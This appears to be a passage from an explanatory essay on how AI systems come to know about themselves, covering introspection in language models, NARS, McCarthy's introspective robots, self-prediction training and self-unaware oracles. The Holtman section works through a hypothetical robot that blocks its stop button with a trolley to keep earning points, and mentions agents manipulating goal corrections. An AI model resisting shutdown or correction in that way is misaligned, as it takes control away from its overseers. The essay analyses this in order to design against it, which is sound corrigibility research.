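The most direct evidence for a shared circuit concerns attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Macar and colleagues had found a mechanism that reports anomalies. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a model that learned to report simple internal signals, and finds that components involved in detecting artificial changes also help to report naturally arising signals. The two sets of heads overlapped moderately, and the paper suggests that the circuit for reporting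 natural signals may include the anomaly detector along with other parts.

If this result holds up, general training can produce components that specialise in reporting internal states, giving the network a dedicated mechanism that nobody had to design. The researchers say their results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without such extra training. To test for it in their setting, they propose training a different model to predict the original model's responses.

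## What this means for building systems that know about themselves

Some language models seem to report their internal signals through circuits that nobody planned. Engineers can leave self-knowledge to training like this, or decide in advance which facts a machine will receive about itself and how it may use them.

### One learner for inner and outer facts

Pei Wang's program NARS (non-axiomatic reasoning system) comes close to the view that ordinary learning is enough. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes it as a general-purpose reasoner that always has too little knowledge, memory and time. It therefore keeps every belief open to revision, including its beliefs about itself.

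NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. If $w$ is the amount of evidence about a statement and $w^+$ is the amount in its favour, then with the default settings the belief's frequency $f$ and confidence $c$ are

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}.$$

Suppose the warehouse robot ran NARS and its left wheel slipped on 6 of its first 9 turns. "My left wheel slips" would have a frequency of 0.67 and a confidence of 0.9. If the wheel then slipped on 4 of the next 10 turns, NARS would pool the evidence, lowering the frequency to 10/19, or 0.53, and raising the confidence to 0.95. It would do the same arithmetic for a belief about something outside the robot, such as a conveyor belt that sometimes jams.

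It also describes its own actions in the same form as other people's. "I open the door" relates the term SELF to the door, just as "John opens the door" relates John to the door. The program can therefore imitate people by putting itself in their place. In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues told it that Michael had sold a car and become rich, and gave it the goal of being rich. It derived the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of only 0.28 because the inference rested on a single case.

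Wang and colleagues say that NARS treats internal and external experience in basically the same way. This is true of how it learns from them, but the designers also gave it several things for its own case alone:

- SELF is a reserved term, which the designers linked to the program's built-in operations from the start. NARS never has to find out which system it is, as the warehouse robot did with the dots on the map.
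- In the fuller versions of the design, internal channels carry data about the body, such as energy level and damage, and about the program's thinking. At each step NARS senses which concept it has picked to work on and which task it has derived from which. It can later use these traces to answer where a conclusion came from.
- "Mental operations" act on the program's own mind. With one of them NARS can lower its confidence in a belief, which new evidence on its own never does. Another turns an internal measure of satisfaction into a statement. In one demonstration the measure was 0.65. Until the operation ran, that number could affect what NARS paid attention to, but NARS couldn't reason about it.

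NARS has special channels and a ready-made name for itself, but it applies its ordinary rules to information from those channels. It can therefore correct a mistake about itself with evidence, like any other mistake, but nobody can count on it to know a particular fact about itself when that fact is needed. Some theories make it an axiom that an agent knows what it believes. In NARS, even relations such as "know" and "believe" are mostly acquired, according to *Statement as Term*, a page of Temple University course notes.

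The published demonstrations are small. In one, researchers typed "I am a robot" and "I pick up trash" into NARS, then asked it a question about itself, and it answered that it is a robot who picks up trash. This shows that the program can combine facts about itself, but not that it can discover them.

### A monitor that reads internal state

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, wanted designers to decide in advance what a robot could know about its own mind. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he argued that a robot would need "quite a lot" of such knowledge to do ordinary tasks for people, and sketched parts of a logical language for it. A version revised up to 2002 divides a robot's information into a part that the robot can observe and a part that it can't. McCarthy calls what the robot learns by observing the first part introspective knowledge.

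The designer then has to choose what to make observable. In *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, McCarthy (2004) counts battery level and available memory among the easy items. His list also includes the system's current activities, its knowledge and lack of knowledge, its purposes and fears, and the actions it is free to choose. He also wanted a robot to be able to explain why it *doesn't* believe something.

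His main example of using such knowledge is a robot that concludes it can't answer a question from memory and so has to look elsewhere. The warehouse robot does something similar when it stops to check a shelf, but it has no belief about its confidence. If it believed "I don't know whether shelf 14 is empty", it could ask robot 8, plan to drive past the shelf later, or warn a customer that the order may be late.

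However, ignorance is harder to observe than knowledge. If the robot's memory is a list of shelves, a missing entry shows that it doesn't know the answer. But if the answer might follow from several stored facts, the robot has to search for a proof, and in a rich enough logic no method can always determine whether one exists. A practical monitor would have to report something weaker than "I don't know", such as "I searched for two seconds and found no answer".

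McCarthy's robot and Wang and colleagues' program, NARS, both get facts about themselves by observing. The two approaches therefore differ less than Wang and colleagues suggest when they say that McCarthy's designer assumes the system has certain facts about its own mind. McCarthy calls the results of this observation knowledge, while NARS treats them as evidence that may be wrong. McCarthy also acknowledged that programs with much introspection did not yet exist.

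Dumbrava (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations for Semantic Cognition in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the monitor a larger role. He describes an agent's beliefs as a collection of sentences in a structured space. One operation, "assimilation", brings in new beliefs, and a separate one, "meta-assimilation", brings in beliefs about beliefs. The agent also monitors its mental load and how its beliefs change over time to decide where to direct its effort. Dumbrava considers letting the system learn both operations, so a dedicated mechanism need not be fixed.

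Monitoring changes in confidence can reveal problems that no single figure would. If the robot's confidence that shelf 14 is empty goes from 70% to 35%, back to 75% and down to 30% over four visits, the camera may be faulty, or someone may keep emptying and refilling the shelf. The monograph is theoretical, though, so the case for a separate operation rests on the design rather than on results.

A monitor that writes into the store it reads from can increase its own workload. If a robot has 1,000 beliefs and the monitor adds a belief about each, its second pass will cover 2,000, half of them about the other half. The designer has to decide how many levels of beliefs about beliefs are worth having.

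A monitor also has to be kept up to date with the program it observes. If an engineer changes where the shelf program stores its probabilities but forgets to update the monitor, the monitor will keep copying numbers from the old place, and nothing in the copying will reveal the mistake. A general learner that received the same readings could detect that they no longer predicted when the robot stopped to check a shelf. This is a good reason to treat a monitor's output as one more sensor reading.

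### Self-knowledge that the planner can't use

An agent that knows about itself may use that knowledge in ways its designers don't want. For example, a robot that knows pressing its stop button will end its work has a reason to keep people away from the button. Holtman deals with this kind of problem by separating what an agent learns from what it plans with.

His agents work in four steps:

1. A learning system builds a model of the real world from the agent's record.
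2. The agent constructs a second model, the "planning world", which differs from the first in ways the designer has chosen.
3. It finds the action with the highest expected utility in the planning world.
4. It performs that action in the real world.

Holtman uses a dice game to introduce the idea of a deliberately altered model. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. Holtman then changes the model so that the red die has a six on every face. The total is higher in the altered game unless the original red die also came up six, so it is higher with probability 5/6. Working this out doesn't require a false belief about the dice.

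A simplified example shows how this could protect a stop button. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a point for each parcel and has 10 parcels left. It has learned that the manager has a 30% chance of pressing the button after the fifth. It could block the button with a trolley, but this would take as long as delivering one parcel.

| Plan | Expected points in the real world | Expected points if the button does nothing |
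|---|---:|---:|
| Leave the button alone | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 | 10 |
| Block the button | 9 | 9 |

A robot that plans with an accurate model blocks the button, but one that plans as if the button were disconnected leaves it alone. The manager can still stop the second robot because the real button works. Planning this way loses the robot half a point on average. The learning system still correctly predicts that a press would stop the robot, but the planner doesn't act on that prediction.

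Holtman applies the method to an emergency stop button, to an interlock that halts an agent before it undergoes an intelligence explosion, and to a terminal through which people can correct the agent's goals. In the last design, he suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate the corrections. All three are mathematical designs for hypothetical machines.

These methods work only if the designer can find the right part of the model. In a diagram, a designer can point to the arrow from the button to the motors and remove it. A learned model may have no such arrow. Suppose deliveries in the log stop soon after the manager walks towards the button. The learner may predict the stop from her walk alone, which would give the planner a reason to get in her way even though the button does nothing in its model.

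The learned function $M$, which predicts the agent's policy from its record, is easier to keep apart from the planner because it is separate software. A designer could show its predictions to the warehouse staff and withhold them from the planner. But the planner would then plan as if the robot will carry out every plan. Wyeth's robot in the nuclear disaster site needed a planner that took the robot's past misbehaviour into account.

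### Training a network to predict itself

A designer can also make self-knowledge part of what a network learns. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave networks a second task alongside the main one, which was to predict some of their own activations. Training minimised the sum of two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i - a_i)^2.$$

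$L_c$ is the penalty for mistakes on the main task, $a_i$ is the actual activation of neuron $i$, and $\hat a_i$ is the network's prediction of it. The weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set how much each task counts.

The main tasks were to recognise handwritten digits, sort small photographs into ten categories, and tell whether a film review was positive. The researchers trained ten copies of each version of each network. They then removed the outputs used for self-prediction to compare the rest of the network with an ordinary one.

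In all three tasks, the networks with self-prediction were simpler by two measures. The weights in their final layer were less spread out, and they effectively used fewer parameters, by one estimate. That estimate generally fell further as training put more emphasis on self-prediction.

Premakumar and colleagues found that self-prediction had little benefit for the main task: accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on the images, and rose slightly on the film reviews. The two smallest digit networks, with 64 and 128 neurons in the hidden layer, largely failed to learn the digits when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50. The estimate of their effective size also became unreliable.

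Both $\hat a_i$ and $a_i$ depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the penalty by improving the prediction or by changing the value being predicted. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for one image and 5 for another, and the network predicts 4 for both. The average squared error is 1. If training changes the neuron's value to 4 for both images, the error falls to zero. The prediction is the same as before, but the neuron no longer helps the network tell the images apart.

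These results are therefore better evidence that self-prediction makes a network predictable than that it gives the network knowledge of itself. In the digit and review networks, the predicting layer takes its input directly from the layer it predicts, so it could in principle score perfectly by copying each value. Such copying would be a learned version of Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism, and a very limited kind of self-knowledge.

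Predictability may still be worth having. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that networks which learn to predict themselves should also be easier for others to predict, and therefore better at cooperating. They cite an earlier study in which agents with a model of their own attention did slightly better alone and much better in groups. But their own networks only sorted images and reviews, and never had to predict one another.

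Language models have since been trained to report simple internal signals. A designer who wants accurate reports could guard against the loophole in the formula by letting training adjust the report but not the state it describes. The system would then have to learn about its states as they are. It would probably lose most of the simplification, which came from changing those states.

### Systems that should not know about themselves

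Some designers want systems that know less about themselves. Steven Byrnes once proposed a "self-unaware" oracle, which would answer questions from a model of the world without knowing that it is part of that world or that its answers affect the world. It would therefore have no reason to choose answers based on their effects.

If Byrnes's later argument is right, a general predictive learner will model itself whenever that helps it predict its data, so a designer who wants a self-unaware system has to restrict the data. Leaving out the self-model would be an easy alternative if self-models needed a module of their own. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend limiting what NARS does by controlling its experience rather than by giving it a special design, though NARS could hardly be self-unaware, since it starts with the concept SELF.

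Withholding internal data, such as activations and logs, is only the first step in keeping a system from learning about itself. For example, an oracle might forecast how many robots will be in aisle 3 of a warehouse at noon. If the warehouse publishes the forecasts and they end up in the records the oracle learns from, the oracle can learn about "the forecaster" the same way it learns about the warehouse manager, without identifying itself as the forecaster. To make that connection, it needs a way to match the published forecasts to its own.

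Deleting its memory of past answers would not be enough to prevent this. A deterministic program can work out what it would have answered on a past day and notice that the published forecasts match. Other accurate forecasters would often match too, so its best clue that the forecasts are its own would be that they contain the mistakes it would have made.

The safest course would be to train the oracle only on records from before its first forecast, and to remove texts about systems like it. But then it couldn't learn about a new aisle, or anything else that had changed since. A designer who can't accept this limitation could use the planning-world method, which Holtman also applies to an oracle. The oracle could still know that people read its forecasts, as long as it chose them using a model in which people's reading them had no effect.

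An oracle's answers can also affect its later ones even if it has no self-knowledge. Suppose robots avoid aisles with a high forecast, so that the number of robots in aisle 3 is always 6 minus the forecast. A simple program first forecasts 2, the count from before it was installed, and 4 robots turn up. From then on it forecasts the average of the counts since its first forecast. It forecasts 4 and counts 2, then forecasts 3 and counts 3, and it stays at 3 from then on. This is the only forecast that comes true when the robots act on it, and the program found it just by taking averages. So being right about something its own forecasts affect doesn't prove that an oracle has a model of itself.

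### Two sources for the same words

Suppose two robots report "I am 70% confident that shelf 14 is empty". One reads the figure from its stored probabilities. The other has learned that about 70% of shelves are empty in the afternoon and that robots usually report that figure. If most of the second robot's stored probabilities are near 70%, it will usually be right about its own confidence, and a designer who rewards accurate reports will reward both robots.

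An engineer can tell the two robots apart by changing the stored probability and keeping everything else, including the camera image, the same. If she sets the probability to 30% on some trials and 90% on others, the first robot's reports will follow it, while the second robot will keep reporting 70%. She can also dim the image while holding the stored probability at 70%, and if a report changes, it must have come from the image.

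She should also watch what the robot does. It stops to check a shelf when its confidence is between 40% and 80%, so if she changes the stored probability from 90% to 60%, it should begin stopping to check. If the report changes but the driving doesn't, the monitor is accurately reading a number that no longer guides the robot, rather than the state people wanted to know about.

These tests are simple to run on a robot that keeps each probability in a labelled place. It is hard to change one state in a neural network without changing others, and Singh and colleagues raised this objection to the experiment that inserted a false answer into Gemma's activations. NARS has an advantage here because it pools two judgements only when they rest on separate evidence, so it has to keep track of where its evidence came from. A designer could use these records to tell whether NARS got "I pick up trash"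 from being told it or from observing itself do it.

Engineers who train a system to report on itself could include trials in which they alter its states, so that it can't get a perfect score from general knowledge alone. They would need to save some kinds of alteration for testing, or they couldn't tell whether the system had learned to read its states or only to recognise the kinds of trial used in training.

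### A specification for the warehouse robot

The four beliefs of the warehouse robot need different amounts of special treatment.

| Belief | Channel | Update rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My left wheel slips" | Wheel counter, camera and record of commands | Conditioning | Replace the wheel with a good one and see whether the belief fades |
| "I just turned left" | Command log with a mark on the robot's own commands, and the camera for the movement | Conditioning on the movement; for the command, intervention or conditioning with an accurate self-model | Push the robot round without a command, then command a turn and hold it still |
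| "I am 70% confident the shelf is empty" | A reading of the stored probability that guides its driving | Conditioning, with the reading as evidence that may be out of date | Change the stored probability and see whether both the report and the driving follow |
| "I am the robot in aisle 3" | Shared map, with the robot's own commands and sensor readings | Conditioning, with one hypothesis for each robot on the map | Swap two robots' labels on the map and see whether each finds its new one |

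The designer can choose between the two rules for the turn by listing every input to the steering program. The intervention rule is safe only if the belief system also receives all of those inputs, and it did not receive the smoke sensor's.

The check on the robot's confidence tests only whether the report matches the stored probability. The designer also has to compare that probability with what is on the shelves, because an overconfident robot can report its confidence accurately and still mislead anyone who relies on the report.

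The last method would still fail with two robots that run the same program in identical aisles, unless the designer has each robot choose a few of its moves at random.
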